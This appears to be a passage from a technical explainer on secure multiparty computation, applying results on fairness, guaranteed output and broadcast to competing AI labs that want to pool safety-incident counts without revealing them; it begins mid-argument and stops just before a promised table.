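For example, labs A, B and C, with incident counts of 12, 30 and 7, could compute the highest count under a rule that no entry may exceed 50. If nobody interferes, the result is 30. If C disrupts the setup, A and B output 50, which C could also have caused by claiming 50 incidents.

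### How many labs, and how many cheaters

The table applies the theorem, and the older result for when fewer than a third of the labs cheat, to groups of three to nine labs. Each cell gives the symmetric functions the labs can compute with full security over private links. A dash means that half or more of the labs cheat.

| Labs | 1 cheater | 2 cheaters | 3 cheaters | 4 cheaters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
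| 3 | 1-dominated | – | – | – |
| 4 | All | – | – | – |
| 5 | All | 1-dominated | – | – |
| 6 | All | 2-dominated | – | – |
| 7 | All | All | 1-dominated | – |
| 8 | All | All | 2-dominated | – |
| 9 | All | All | 3-dominated | 1-dominated |

If any one lab can dominate a function, any two or three can too, so the 1-dominated functions can be computed in every case in the table.

Three labs that expect at most one cheater can compute only 1-dominated functions, but if they recruit a fourth lab and still expect at most one cheater, they can compute any function. With up to two cheaters, the restriction loosens at six labs and disappears at seven.

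Five labs can also guarantee every statistic if they plan for one cheater instead of two, but if two cheat, the honest labs may be unable to tell.

### The verdict on particular statistics

To apply the theorem to a statistic, we find the smallest group of labs that can always force one particular result. In the next table, each lab enters either a yes-or-no answer or a whole number from 0 to a cap *M*. The conclusions about the alarm, the all-clear, parity and the six-lab version of "at least two labs" come from Cohen and colleagues. The others are derived from their theorem.

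| Statistic | Result that a group can force | Labs needed to force it | 5 labs, 2 cheaters | 6 labs, 2 cheaters | 9 labs, 3 cheaters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm: has any lab seen the failure? | Yes | 1 | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| All-clear: have all labs passed the test? | No | 1 | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Highest count | *M* | 1 | Possible | Possible | Possible |
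| Lowest count | 0 | 1 | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Have at least two labs seen the failure? | Yes | 2 | Impossible | Possible | Possible |
| Second-highest count | *M* | 2 | Impossible | Possible | Possible |
| Highest and lowest count from the same entries | *M* and 0 | 2 | Impossible | Possible | Possible |
| Name of the lab with the highest count, or "tie" | Tie | 2 | Impossible | Possible | Possible |
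| Third-highest count | *M* | 3 | Impossible | Impossible | Possible |
| Median | *M* or 0 | At least half | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Exact total, mean, parity, histogram, full ranking | None | – | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

"Impossible" here means impossible with full security over private links. The results for five labs with two cheaters also hold for three labs with one cheater and seven labs with three, except that the third-highest of three counts is the lowest.

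The exact total fails because any lab outside the group can still change it. The mean, parity (whether the total is odd or even) and a histogram of how many labs fall into each band fail for the same reason. A full ranking fails because two labs outside the group can always swap places.

Small changes to how a statistic is defined can determine whether it can be guaranteed. If the labs publish the name of the lab with the highest count and break ties alphabetically, the alphabetically first lab can force its own name by entering *M*. But no group of up to a third of the labs can force a name unless it includes that lab, so the statistic cannot be guaranteed. If the labs report "tie" instead, any two of them can force that result by both entering *M*, and the statistic can be guaranteed for six labs with two cheaters. The highest count also needs a cap, though a cap of a billion is enough.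 Without one, another lab could always enter a larger number, so no lab could force a particular maximum.

The row with both the highest and the lowest count shows that two statistics that can each be guaranteed separately cannot always be guaranteed together. One lab can force the maximum to *M* or the minimum to 0, but it cannot do both with one entry. Five labs could compute the two in separate runs, but a cheating lab could enter a high number in one and a low number in the other.

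The theorem covers only symmetric functions, so it does not apply to a computation that gives each lab only its own rank.

### Only alarms, for three labs with yes-or-no entries

There are 256 possible functions when three labs each enter yes or no. Before the theorem, Cohen and Lindell had shown that 16 of these can have guaranteed output over private links and that 110 cannot, because guaranteeing their output would give the labs a broadcast channel.

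The rest follow from the theorem. In a 1-dominated function, each lab has an entry that forces *y\**, so the output can differ from *y\** only if all three labs avoid theirs. With yes-or-no entries, only one combination does this. There are eight possible combinations and two choices for *y\**, which gives 16 functions, the same 16 that Cohen and Lindell found. The two constant functions, whose output is always "yes" or always "no", bring the total to 18. The remaining 128, including parity, cannot be guaranteed against even one cheater.

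The 16 non-constant functions are all alarms with some of the answers relabelled. For instance, the all-clear is an alarm that goes off when any lab enters "no".

### Robust statistics are the ones that fail

For the *r*-th highest of *n* counts, the labs need min(*r*, *n* − *r* + 1) ≤ *n* − 2*t*. This condition is also a derivation. Any *r* labs can force the result to *M* by all entering *M*, and any *n* − *r* + 1 labs can force it to 0 by all entering 0, since only *r* − 1 labs remain that could have a higher count. A group too small to do either cannot force any result, because the others could still produce 0 by all entering 0, or *M* by all entering *M*.

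Nine labs with three cheaters among them can compute any of the three highest or three lowest counts, but none of the middle three. Labs can never compute the median in this range, because forcing it takes at least half of the labs and *n* − 2*t* is at most a third of *n*.

This is awkward, because the median would otherwise suit labs that don't trust each other's figures. One absurd entry can shift a total by any amount up to the cap, but can move the median only as far as a neighbouring count. However, if a few false entries cannot control a statistic, then by definition a few labs do not dominate it.

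Cohen and Lindell prove that three participants cannot guarantee a majority vote, and their argument can be extended to the median, as derived here. Suppose labs A, B and C could compute a median with full security. C sends a number, say 89, to A and B, and then each lab enters the number it has into the median computation. If C is honest and B cheats, A and C both enter 89, so the median is 89 whatever B enters. If C cheats by sending A and B different numbers, they still receive the same median, because the computation gives every lab the same output. The labs would therefore have built a broadcast channel, which is impossible for three labs when one may cheat.

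### Asking whether the total is high

Labs that cannot publish their total might ask only whether it has reached some threshold *T*. Another derivation shows that a group of *k* labs can force "yes" if its members can reach *T* on their own, so that *kM* ≥ *T*. The group can force "no" if the other labs cannot reach *T* on their own, so that (*n* − *k*)*M* < *T*. If neither condition holds, the result depends on what the other labs enter.

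With *k* set to *n* − 2*t* and a cap of 50 incidents per lab, this gives the following thresholds:

| Labs | Cheaters | Largest possible total | Thresholds the labs can use | Thresholds they cannot use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 150 | Up to 50, or 101 and above | 51 to 100 |
| 5 | 2 | 250 | Up to 50, or 201 and above | 51 to 200 |
| 6 | 2 | 300 | Up to 100, or 201 and above | 101 to 200 |
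| 9 | 3 | 450 | Up to 150, or 301 and above | 151 to 300 |

So the three labs can guarantee an answer to whether they had at least 40 incidents, but not to whether they had at least 75.

With a low threshold of 40, a cheating lab can make the answer "yes" when it should be "no". But if the honest labs have had 40 incidents between them, it cannot hide them, because the answer is "yes" whether or not the run completes. With a high threshold of 101, a cheating lab can always make the answer "no", either by entering 0 or by disrupting the setup, so a "no" gives the honest labs little assurance.

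Similarly, a cheater can inflate the highest count but cannot hide an honest lab's high figure. It can always force the lowest count to 0. For safety incidents, labs will usually prefer a statistic where the result a cheater can force is the alarming one.

### A total with a ceiling

The labs can ask about every threshold from 1 to *M* at once, because a lab that enters *M* forces all the answers to "yes". Taken together, the answers amount to a total that is exact below *M* and reads "*M* or more" from there on. This capped total is 1-dominated, so any number of labs can compute it with full security as long as fewer than half of them cheat. (This is a derivation, like the rest of the results on totals.)

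With counts of 12, 30 and 7 and a cap of 50, the three labs would learn that their total is 49. If there were one more incident, they would learn only that the total is 50 or more. They can avoid this by setting a higher cap. If they allow entries up to 1,000, they learn any total up to 999 exactly, which is enough if they expect a few dozen incidents. The theorem rules out an exact total only when the results can exceed what *n* − 2*t* labs could claim on their own. Six labs with two cheaters can therefore set the cap at 2*M*, and nine with three can set it at 3*M*.

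The labs have to compare the hidden total with the ceiling inside the protocol and reveal only the capped result. If they instead added up their shares and announced the column totals, everyone would see the exact figure, even if they had agreed to ignore anything above the ceiling.

The main drawback is that any one lab can force the result "1,000 or more" in any quarter, either by entering 1,000 or by disrupting the setup. If the labs normally have a few dozen incidents, the honest ones will suspect cheating, but they can't tell from the result who cheated or rule out a real disaster at one of the labs. They also learn nothing else about the total.

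A high cap also lets a cheating lab inflate the total by more. With a cap of 50, C could add at most 43 false incidents to its real 7. With a cap of 1,000, it can enter 800, and A and B will receive a total of 842 that looks like any other exact result.

### Adding a way to withdraw

The labs can avoid the second drawback by adding a separate entry, "withdraw", that forces a result. Each lab can still report at most 50 incidents, but if any lab enters "withdraw", the result is "no total". Since each lab can force "no total", the new function is 1-dominated, and three labs can compute it with full security. If nobody withdraws or disrupts the run, they receive their exact total, from 0 to 150.

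Larger groups can prevent a single lab from blocking the total by withdrawing. For example, six labs, up to two of which may cheat, can agree to count a single withdrawal as an entry of 0 and to return "no total" only if at least two labs withdraw. Any two labs can still force "no total", so the function is 2-dominated, as the theorem requires.

This derivation works for any statistic, including the median, the histogram and the full ranking, because whether a function is dominated depends on which entries and results the labs allow, and they can always allow one more entry and one more result. The guarantee is weaker than the name "full security" suggests. Every honest lab is sure to receive an output, but *n* − 2*t* cheaters can force that output to be "no total" if they decide to do so before learning anything about the other labs' figures.

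## What can be computed if the labs accept that a run may be called off?

Three or more labs can compute any function fairly over private links, including their exact total, if fewer than half of them cheat and they let a cheater call off the run before anyone has learned anything. They can guarantee the output of only some functions. When three labs each enter yes or no, for example, they can guarantee 18 of the 256 possible functions against one cheater, but they can compute all 256 fairly.

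The "withdraw" entry from the previous section explains why. Cohen and Lindell define fairness by letting cheating labs send the clerk an extra entry, "abort", which leaves everyone without a result. A fair protocol for the total is therefore the same as a fully secure protocol for the total with a veto, and a veto makes any function 1-dominated. This derivation explains the result more than it proves it, because the protocol behind the domination theorem is itself built from a fair one. Fitzi, Gisin and colleagues had already proved the result directly, even for cheaters with unlimited computing power, in *Unconditional Byzantine Agreement and Multi-Party Computation Secure Against Dishonest Minorities from Scratch*.

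### Sharing the result before revealing it

A fair protocol must prevent C from learning the total and then stopping before the others learn it. *From Fairness to Full Security in Multiparty Computation* (Cohen, Haitner and colleagues, 2021) describes a standard way to do this when a majority of the labs are honest and they have a broadcast channel. The labs first run a protocol that gives each of them only a share of the result, and then they exchange the shares.

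In the earlier example with Shamir's scheme, A, B and C held the shares 63, 77 and 91 of their total, 49. If C stops the run while the labs are still computing these shares, it has at most its own, which tells it nothing. Once the shares exist, C is too late, because A and B can recover 49 from their own two. (The shares also need tags like those of Rabin and Ben-Or, so that C cannot spoil the recovery by announcing a false share.)

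But A and B must agree on whether the first stage has finished. Suppose A thinks it has and B thinks it has not. A sends its share, 63, to the others, while B stops and sends nothing. C combines 63 with its own 91 and learns the total. A is left with a single share, so neither honest lab gets a result. The labs therefore need a way to agree, without a broadcast channel, on whether to continue.

### Agreeing on a list of keys, or agreeing to stop

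Detectable broadcast fills this gap, because all honest labs accept the same message or all abort. (The 2014 version of Cohen and Lindell's paper uses the name "weak broadcast" for this. Elsewhere that name often means something weaker, in which one honest lab may accept a message while another gets none.)

Lamport proved in 1983 that protocols without random choices cannot achieve detectable broadcast once a third of the participants may cheat. According to the conference slides of Fitzi and colleagues, folklore wrongly extended this to protocols that use randomness or cryptography. Their own protocol uses digital signatures, which a lab makes with a secret key and others check with a matching public key. It works for any number of cheaters:

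1. Each lab generates a pair of keys at random and sends the public one to all the others.
2. Each lab forwards the public keys it received. A lab is satisfied if all the copies of every key match.
3. Each lab announces whether it is satisfied, using a signed broadcast procedure that Dolev and Strong published in 1983. This procedure is reliable if all honest labs hold the same list of keys.
4. A lab accepts the list if every lab, including itself, said that it was satisfied. Otherwise it stops.

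The third step works even though the labs use the keys to vote on whether to accept them. Suppose that A and B are honest and B is satisfied. A forwarded exactly the keys it had received, and they matched B's copies, so A and B hold the same list. The signed broadcasts are then reliable, so both labs see the same votes and accept or reject the list together. If neither A nor B is satisfied, the signed broadcasts may fail, but each lab still rejects the list because of its own vote.

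The whole test takes *t* + 3 rounds, or four for three labs with one cheater. A version that is secure against unlimited computing power takes *t* + 5, or seven for six labs with two cheaters, where the two-threshold test in the previous section needed up to 342. However, any one lab can stop the faster test, while a lone cheater among the six cannot stop the two-threshold test.

If the labs accept the keys, they run an honest-majority protocol and use the signed procedure for each broadcast, which takes *t* + 1 rounds. As with the two-threshold test, cheaters can stop the run only before any lab has entered its figure.

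### What a broadcast channel would add

Cohen and Lindell prove that if participants can compute a function fairly with a broadcast channel, they can also do so without one, however many of them cheat, provided that secure digital signatures exist. The proof uses the substitution just described.

A broadcast channel matters a great deal for guaranteed output. With one, participants can guarantee the output of any function they can compute fairly. Cohen and Lindell show this by adapting a general method from Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson (1987) for making participants follow a protocol. Each lab first commits to its figure and its random numbers. It then sends a zero-knowledge proof with every message, which shows that it computed the message correctly but discloses nothing else.

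If C's proof fails, the lab that checked it can prove this to all the others over the broadcast channel. It waits until the run ends, because another cheater might already have the result and stopping early would then be unfair. The labs expose C only if the run produces no result. They then remove it and start again with a default value in its place. Since the protocol is fair, the cheaters learned nothing from the failed run and gain no advantage from repeating it. Each failure removes one cheater, so the labs need at most *t* + 1 runs.

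Without a broadcast channel, repeating a fair run does not help the labs guarantee an output. Cohen and Lindell consider labs that can call on a clerk who computes the function fairly, as often as they like. Cheaters can make every call fail, so a protocol that guarantees output must work even if the clerk never returns a result. The labs could therefore run such a protocol without the clerk.

The exception is when cheaters may fall silent but never lie. A lab that misses a message can then report the sender, and the others can believe the report. They remove the silent lab and start again, so a fair protocol is enough to guarantee output. The lack of a broadcast channel is therefore not an obstacle for labs that worry only about a partner dropping out halfway.

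### A guaranteed majority vote would be a broadcast channel

To show that fairness differs from guaranteed output, Cohen and Lindell needed a function that participants can compute fairly but not with guaranteed output. Broadcast is one, but it involves no private data, so they chose a more ordinary computation, a majority vote among three participants.

The proof works as it did for the median. C sends a yes-or-no answer to A and B, each lab votes for the answer it has, and A and B take the result as C's message. A guaranteed vote would therefore give the three labs a broadcast channel, which they cannot have with one cheater.

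The proof depends on the guarantee that A and B always receive a result. If the vote were only fair, C could make both abort, and the labs would have built only a detectable broadcast, which is possible.

The same construction works for other functions of three yes-or-no entries. The sender needs one entry that makes the result "yes" and another that makes it "no", in each case as long as at least one of the two recipients votes as instructed. The recipients can vote in four combinations, and for each of the sender's entries, at least three of the four must give the intended result. This can happen in five ways for each entry, and either entry can be the one for "yes", so there are 2 × 5 × 5 = 50 suitable functions for each possible sender. Each pair of senders shares 16 functions, including 8 that suit all three senders. That leaves 3 × 50 − 3 × 16 + 8 = 110 functions, the number given in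 the previous section.

This argument does not cover the exact total. A lying recipient can always change a total, so the sender and the honest recipient cannot fix its value by themselves. The ring attack was needed to show that labs cannot guarantee a total.

### Why the labs cannot agree on who stopped the run

C can stop a run without exposing itself, so fear of being caught may not keep it from doing so often. Suppose that in the second step of the key exchange, C falsely tells A that B sent it a different key from the one A received. A's copies of B's key no longer match, so A votes against the list, and everybody stops. B's own copies all matched, and it sees only that A voted no. B would have seen the same if C had been honest and A had voted no maliciously, so it cannot tell which of the two is cheating. A cannot tell whether C misreported B's key or B sent out two different keys.

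No key exchange can avoid this. Cohen and Lindell argue that if one had identified abort, the labs could remove the named cheater and try again, and after at most *t* removals they would hold a common list of keys. That would give them a reliable broadcast channel, which they cannot build from private links alone when a third or more may cheat. So identified abort is impossible in general without a broadcast channel, although some functions allow it.

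Labs cannot both compute the total fairly and name a cheater whenever a run fails. If they could do both, they would be able to remove the cheater, enter a default value for it and repeat the run until they had a result. This would guarantee the total, which is impossible. The same goes for the median and every other symmetric function that is not (*n* − 2*t*)-dominated.

It can also be derived from the domination theorem that the labs can have a veto only if it is anonymous. Suppose a veto by C gave the output "no total, C withdrew". C could force that output but A could not, and there would no longer be a single output that every lab can force. The function would then not be 1-dominated, so three labs could not compute it with full security.

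Cohen describes the danger as a denial-of-service attack, in which cheaters repeatedly stop the computation and nobody ever learns the result. Competing labs may have more to fear from a cheater that stops only some of the runs.

### A lab that stops the run after its bad quarters

Even a fair protocol lets C stop a run because of C's own count. Cohen and Lindell give the example of poker played over a network, where a player dealt a bad hand could call off the game.

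Suppose the three labs compute their total every quarter, and C spoils the key exchange whenever it has had more than 20 incidents. (The labs exchange new keys each time. If they kept the keys from a successful quarter, C would lose this means of stopping them.) Over two hypothetical years, the figures could look like this:

| Quarter | A | B | C | True total | Published total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
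| 1 | 12 | 30 | 7 | 49 | 49 |
| 2 | 15 | 26 | 9 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 11 | 33 | 31 | 75 | None |
| 4 | 14 | 28 | 5 | 47 | 47 |
| 5 | 36 | 31 | 8 | 75 | 75 |
| 6 | 16 | 25 | 38 | 79 | None |
| 7 | 13 | 29 | 6 | 48 | 48 |
| 8 | 9 | 32 | 8 | 49 | 49 |

Every published total is correct, but the series as a whole is misleading. The published average is 53 incidents per quarter, about 10% below the true average of 59. Of the industry's three quarters with 75 or more incidents, only the one for which A was responsible appears in the series.

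C's count explains the whole gap. It averages 34.5 in the two missing quarters and about 7.2 in the six published ones. Since two of the eight runs are missing, this lowers the published average by one-fourth of the difference, or 6.8. The counts of A and B happen to be slightly higher in the published quarters, which reduces the gap to 6. In a long series, the effect of the other labs' counts would disappear if they were unrelated to C's. If the labs tend to have bad quarters together, for instance when a new attack works on all their models, C's vetoes also remove some of its rivals' bad figures, and the published average falls further.

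Fairness limits the damage, because under plain security with abort C could suppress every total above 70. The fifth quarter would then disappear too, and the published average would be 48.6. But if A also stopped the run after its own bad quarters, the labs would get that same series even under fairness. If each of the three labs independently has a bad quarter one time in four and always stops the run when it does, only 42% of the totals appear, all from quarters in which no lab did badly.

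A and B can see that two totals are missing, and each knows that it did not stop the run. They still cannot agree on who did, and an outside reader knows even less. A cautious reader could fill each gap with the lowest and the highest possible total, 0 and 150, which puts the average for the two years between 40 and 77. That range is valid, but too wide to show whether safety is improving.

If the labs treated a missing total as a bad one, C would gain less by hiding a bad quarter. With the capped total, this happens automatically.

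### When some labs get the total and others do not

All of this assumes that the honest labs agree on whether there is a result. Goldwasser and Lindell's *Secure Multi-Party Computation without Agreement* (2005) drops that requirement too. It shows that participants can securely compute any function without a broadcast channel, however many of them cheat, if some honest participants may receive the result while others abort. Cryptographers had generally believed that any meaningful secure computation needed a broadcast channel once a third of the participants might cheat.

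As a substitute for broadcast, the labs send and forward messages without voting on them. The sender gives its message to all the other labs, which forward it to one another. A lab accepts the message if all its copies match and aborts otherwise. Two honest labs can never accept different messages, because each would have received the other's copy and noticed the difference. But one may accept while the other aborts. If A sends everyone 63 and C tells B that it received 70, B aborts, although A has no reason to.

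This takes two rounds per broadcast, however many labs may cheat, and needs no keys. Replacing every broadcast in an existing protocol this way preserves privacy, correctness and independence of inputs. The new protocol is not fair, even if the original was. C may learn the total first and then decide that A will receive it and B will not. If A later tells B that the total was 49, B cannot check whether that is true.

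For a published series, that is worse than an anonymous veto, because C can base its decision on the total, and A and B may disagree about which quarters have a total. The labs can restore agreement by adding a step in which each lab reports through detectable broadcast whether it received the result, and all of them discard it unless everyone did. This doesn't restore fairness, because C has already seen the total.

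Goldwasser and Lindell also have a version with partial fairness, in which the labs designate one lab in advance. If that lab is honest, the cheaters learn the result only if everyone does. If it cheats, it can see the result first and choose which other labs receive it.

They argue that agreement is separate from security, and that the known limits on broadcast therefore have little bearing on secure computation itself. Separating the two is reasonable for labs that each want a benchmark for internal use, since any lab that receives a total knows it is correct. Labs that want to publish a common figure also need agreement. If fewer than half of them cheat, they can get both agreement and fairness by exchanging keys first, though each broadcast then takes *t* + 1 rounds instead of two.

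## What is left when half or more of the labs may cheat?

If two labs, A and B, want to count their combined incidents, one cheater is already half of the group. Fair protocols that rely on an honest majority do not work here, because any shares that let the honest labs recover the result would let the cheaters recover it first.

A and B could instead exchange information about the result little by little, so that neither is ever far ahead. But even a small lead can break fairness.

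### Coin flips between two labs

Suppose labs A and B want to flip a coin by exchanging messages in *r* rounds, and their coins agree with probability 1/2 + *ε* when both labs are honest. Cleve (1986) proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* that one lab can always bias the other's coin by at least *ε*/(4*r* + 1). If honest labs always agree, *ε* is 1/2, so in a ten-round protocol one lab can make one outcome of the other's coin come up at least 51.2% of the time instead of 50%.

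The proof uses the coin each lab would output if the other stopped sending messages. An honest lab must still output something, so it has this fallback coin at every point. Before the first message, the two fallback coins are independent and agree about half the time. At the end they agree with probability 1/2 + *ε*. Some messages in between must therefore make agreement more likely, and a cheater can exploit any message that does.

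Suppose A wants B's coin to be 0. Just before sending a given message, A checks its own fallback. If it is 0, A sends the message and then stops, so B uses its updated fallback. If it is 1, A stops without sending the message, so B uses its old fallback. A can aim for 1 in the same way. The biases of these two strategies add up to exactly the amount by which the message raises the probability of agreement.

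The labs send 2*r* messages, so there are 4*r* such strategies, plus one in which A never sends anything. The biases of these strategies add up to at least *ε*, so at least one strategy has a bias of at least *ε*/(4*r* + 1). The cheater only has to run the normal program and decide when to stop, so stronger encryption does not help.

Cleve extends the result to larger groups by dividing the labs into two halves and treating each half as a single party. The bound shrinks as the number of labs and channels grows, but it never reaches zero, and it holds for any kind of channel, including a broadcast channel.

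More rounds reduce the bias. In a simple protocol that Cleve describes, the labs flip *r* coins in turn and take the majority. A lab that stops early changes the balance by at most one coin, which gives a bias of order 1/√*r*. *Fair Coin Flipping* (Buchbinder, Haitner and colleagues, 2021) reports that nobody improved on a 1985 protocol for more than two decades. *Secure Multiparty Computation with Partial Fairness* (Beimel, Omri and Orlov, 2018) reports that Moran, Naor and Segev eventually reduced the bias to order 1/*r* for two parties.

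### A fair total would give an unbiased coin

A bias of one percentage point may not matter when labs toss a coin to decide whom an auditor visits first. The more important consequence of Cleve's theorem is that labs cannot fairly compute any statistic that would give them an unbiased coin.

If A and B could fairly compute how many of them have seen a certain failure, with each entering 0 or 1, they could also flip an unbiased coin, which Cleve's theorem rules out. Each would enter a random bit, and the coin would be the XOR of the two bits, which is 0 if the total is even and 1 if it is odd. If A is honest, both results are equally likely whatever B enters, because B has to choose its entry without knowing A's. If B stops the run, it has learned nothing, so A can flip a coin of its own and the result is still unbiased. The argument from XOR to a coin is standard, and the step from the total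 to XOR is a small derivation. Splitting a larger group into two halves, as Cleve does, extends the result to any group in which half or more may cheat. The mean and the histogram can't be computed fairly either, since both reveal the total.

With an honest majority, labs could compute the total securely by adding a "withdraw" entry or by capping the result. Neither method works when half or more of the labs may cheat. A fully secure total with a "withdraw" entry would be a fair total, which is impossible in this setting.

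The capped total also fails for any cap of at least 3, but the derivation is different. A and B again enter random bits. A can tell from the result and its own bit whether B entered 0 or 1. If so, A uses the parity of the total as the coin flip. Otherwise, A flips its own coin. Both the parity and A's own coin are unbiased, so a protocol for the capped total would also contradict Cleve's theorem.

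### Comparing two counts

*Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Gordon, Hazay and colleagues, 2008) showed that some interesting functions can be computed fairly without an honest majority. For about twenty years, cryptographers had taken Cleve's theorem to mean that this was impossible. One of the paper's examples is the millionaires' problem, which for labs could be whether lab A had more incidents than lab B.

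If no count exceeds 50, the protocol has 51 rounds, numbered 0 to 50. The labs first run a protocol that is only secure with abort, which gives them shares of the answer. They then exchange these shares so that each lab recovers the answer in the round matching its own count. If A had 12 incidents and B had 30, A learns in round 12 that it did not have more than B, and B learns this in round 30.

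A might stop in round 20, when it knows the answer and B does not. B then calculates as if A had 20 incidents and correctly concludes that A did not have more than B. B also reaches the answer "no" if A stops in any later round before B's own. This answer is always correct, because if A gets its answer first, B's count is at least as high as A's. If A stops before round 12, it has learned nothing, and B's answer is one that A could have caused by entering a lower count. A similar argument covers a cheating B.

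The method works for every yes-or-no function that takes entries from a small range and has no "embedded XOR". An embedded XOR is a pair of possible entries for each lab on which the function behaves like XOR. The alarm and the all-clear both qualify.

### The random switching round

Gordon and colleagues also found a protocol for some functions that do contain an embedded XOR. Their example can be read as a question about whether two labs gave different answers. A and B each enter yes or no, and the result is "same" or "different", but A also has a third entry that always makes the result "different". The protocol works as follows:

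1. The labs run a preliminary protocol that is secure with abort. It secretly picks a switching round by repeating a draw with a one-in-five chance of success until it succeeds. The number of draws is the number of the switching round.
2. The same protocol prepares a value for each lab in each round. Before the switching round, A's values combine its real entry with random entries for B, and B's values combine its real entry with random entries for A. From the switching round on, both labs' values are the true result.
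3. The preliminary protocol splits all these values into shares. The labs exchange the shares one round at a time, and A recovers its value first in each round.
4. If one lab stops, the other outputs the last value it recovered. If nobody stops, both output their final value.

If A cheats by stopping before the switching round, it gains nothing, because its values up to then do not depend on B's entry. After that round, B also has the true result. A is ahead only in the switching round, and it cannot tell which round that is. With 100 rounds, the chance that the switch never happens is about two in ten billion.

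A can still guess, so the proof has to show that whatever A achieves by guessing, it could also achieve with the trusted clerk. Suppose both labs enter yes, so the true result is "same", and A stops immediately if its first value is "same". This happens with probability 3/5, of which 1/5 comes from a switch in the first round and 2/5 from a misleading random value. B is then left with a value based on a random choice among A's three entries, which is "same" a third of the time. So the probability that A sees "same" and B outputs "same" is 1/5, and the probability that A sees "same" and B outputs "different" is 2/5.

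The simulator produces the same probabilities with the clerk. With probability 1/5 it enters yes for A, and both labs receive "same". With probability 2/5 it shows A a made-up "same" and then enters either no or the third entry, either of which makes B's result "different". The simulator has no access to B's answer, but if it enters no a third of the time and the third entry otherwise, the probabilities also match when B's answer is no.

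The simulator therefore depends on A's third entry. The plain XOR has no such entry, and no simulator can succeed there. A "withdraw" entry would not help either, because B could recognise the result "no total" and flip its own coin. The third entry avoids this because B cannot tell a forced "different" from a real one.

### Exactly which yes-or-no questions two labs can answer

In 2015, Asharov, Beimel and colleagues settled the two-party case in *Complete Characterization of Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation of Boolean Functions*. We can write a function as a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each of A's possible entries and a column for each of B's. Two labs can compute it fairly if and only if some weighted sum of the rows, or of the columns, is all zeros or all ones. The weights may be negative, but they must add up to 1.

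If one lab can force the result with a single entry, the table has a constant row or column, so the function meets the condition. The XOR table has the rows 0, 1 and 1, 0. Any weighted sum of these rows with weights adding up to 1 gives two numbers that also add up to 1, so it cannot be 0, 0 or 1, 1.

In the following example from Asharov and colleagues, neither lab can force a result, but the weighted sum of the rows is 1, 1, 1, 1:

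| A's entry | B's first entry | B's second entry | B's third entry | B's fourth entry | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The original switching protocol fails for this function because a cheating A that guesses the switching round can use the true result to predict something about B's last fallback value. Asharov and colleagues prevent this by giving B a constant in the round before the switch. This leaves B with less information, but its fallback no longer depends on its entry.

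The condition also covers larger groups if the number of labs is fixed, at most half of them cheat and they have a broadcast channel. The labs can compute a yes-or-no function fairly if and only if every division into two equal halves gives a function that two parties can compute fairly. It follows that four labs with two cheaters can fairly compute whether at least *k* of them have seen a failure, for any *k*. Two labs can force "yes" if *k* is 1 or 2 and "no" if it is 3 or 4, so the two-party function's table always has a constant row. But the labs cannot fairly learn how many of them have seen a failure.

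Much less is known about what can be computed when more than half may cheat. *Revisiting Fairness in MPC* (Dachman-Soled) shows how *n* participants, where *n* is at least eight, can hold a fair majority vote when up to *n*/2 + 1 of them cheat, for example five out of eight.

### An alarm that works against any number of cheaters

Gordon and Katz (2009) showed in *Complete Fairness in Multi-party Computation without an Honest Majority* that any number of labs can compute an alarm with full security even if all but one of them cheat, provided they have a broadcast channel.

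Each lab first broadcasts a commitment to its answer. If any lab doesn't, the honest labs output "yes". Otherwise, the labs compute the alarm with a protocol that only the first lab on the list can stop. If that lab stops it, the others remove the lab, count its answer as "no" and try again. They also remove any lab that enters something other than what it committed to. Eventually, the first lab on the list is honest and everybody gets a result.

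Removing labs one at a time is safe because an alarm's result is "yes" whenever any lab enters "yes". If a cheater has entered "yes", the result is "yes" whatever the honest labs entered, so the cheaters learn nothing from it. If all the cheaters have entered "no", they learn whether an honest lab entered "yes", but removing cheaters does not change the result.

Gordon and Katz also give a fully secure majority vote for three labs, two of which may cheat. It uses a random switching round and prepares fallback values for each pair of labs. If two labs stop, the third outputs its own answer. With the trusted clerk, two cheaters can learn the third lab's vote by entering one yes and one no, or try to outvote it by entering the same answer twice, but not both. The protocol has to preserve this tradeoff in every round, and Gordon and Katz prove that this takes more rounds as the desired level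 of security rises.

### Finding the highest count from the top down

*Towards Characterizing Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Asharov, 2014) shows that a fair protocol can also have more than two possible results, for a class of two-party functions. Labs can compute the highest count fairly by repeating the alarm (this is a derivation).

To find the highest incident count when no count can exceed 50, the labs first ask whether anyone has had 50 incidents. If the answer is "no", they ask whether anyone has had 49 or more, and so on. They stop at the first "yes", which gives the maximum. With counts of 12, 30 and 7, they get twenty "no" answers and then a "yes" at 30.

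A cheater gains nothing by waiting. As long as the run continues, every answer has been "no", so the cheater sees the same answers whatever the honest labs' counts are. Any plan it follows is therefore equivalent to choosing a number at which to say "yes" if nobody has done so before, and it could have given that number to the clerk at the start. By the time it learns the honest maximum, the run is over and everyone has the same result. It also cannot prevent an answer, because each alarm has guaranteed output.

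**The order of the questions matters.** Suppose the labs start with the lowest number and stop at the first "no". C could enter "no" until it learns that a rival has had at least 30 incidents, and only then enter "yes" to push the maximum up to 50. If its rivals' highest count is 12, the run ends there, and C has inflated nothing. With the clerk, C would have to decide whether to inflate before knowing anything about its rivals' counts. Binary search would need far fewer questions but has the same problem, because its questions also depend on earlier answers.

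The top-down method can take as many alarms as the cap, and each alarm may need several attempts. This is reasonable for a cap of 50 but not a billion. Labs with large figures can group them into a few broad bands instead. Labs can find the lowest count the same way, starting from the bottom and asking whether anyone has had *v* incidents or fewer.

### What survives over private links

The alarm protocol needs a broadcast channel. The second half of Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers three or more labs without one. When half or more of the labs may cheat, they can compute a symmetric function with full security if and only if it is 1-dominated and they could compute it with full security if they had a broadcast channel. The proof that these two conditions are sufficient assumes that the cheaters cannot forge digital signatures.

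The first condition comes from the ring attack, which a single cheater can carry out because the remaining labs can always be split into two blocks of at most *t* labs each. For the positive direction, the labs again fall back on the forced result if the key exchange fails.

The table applies both conditions to three labs with two cheaters. The entries for the highest count and the totals are derivations.

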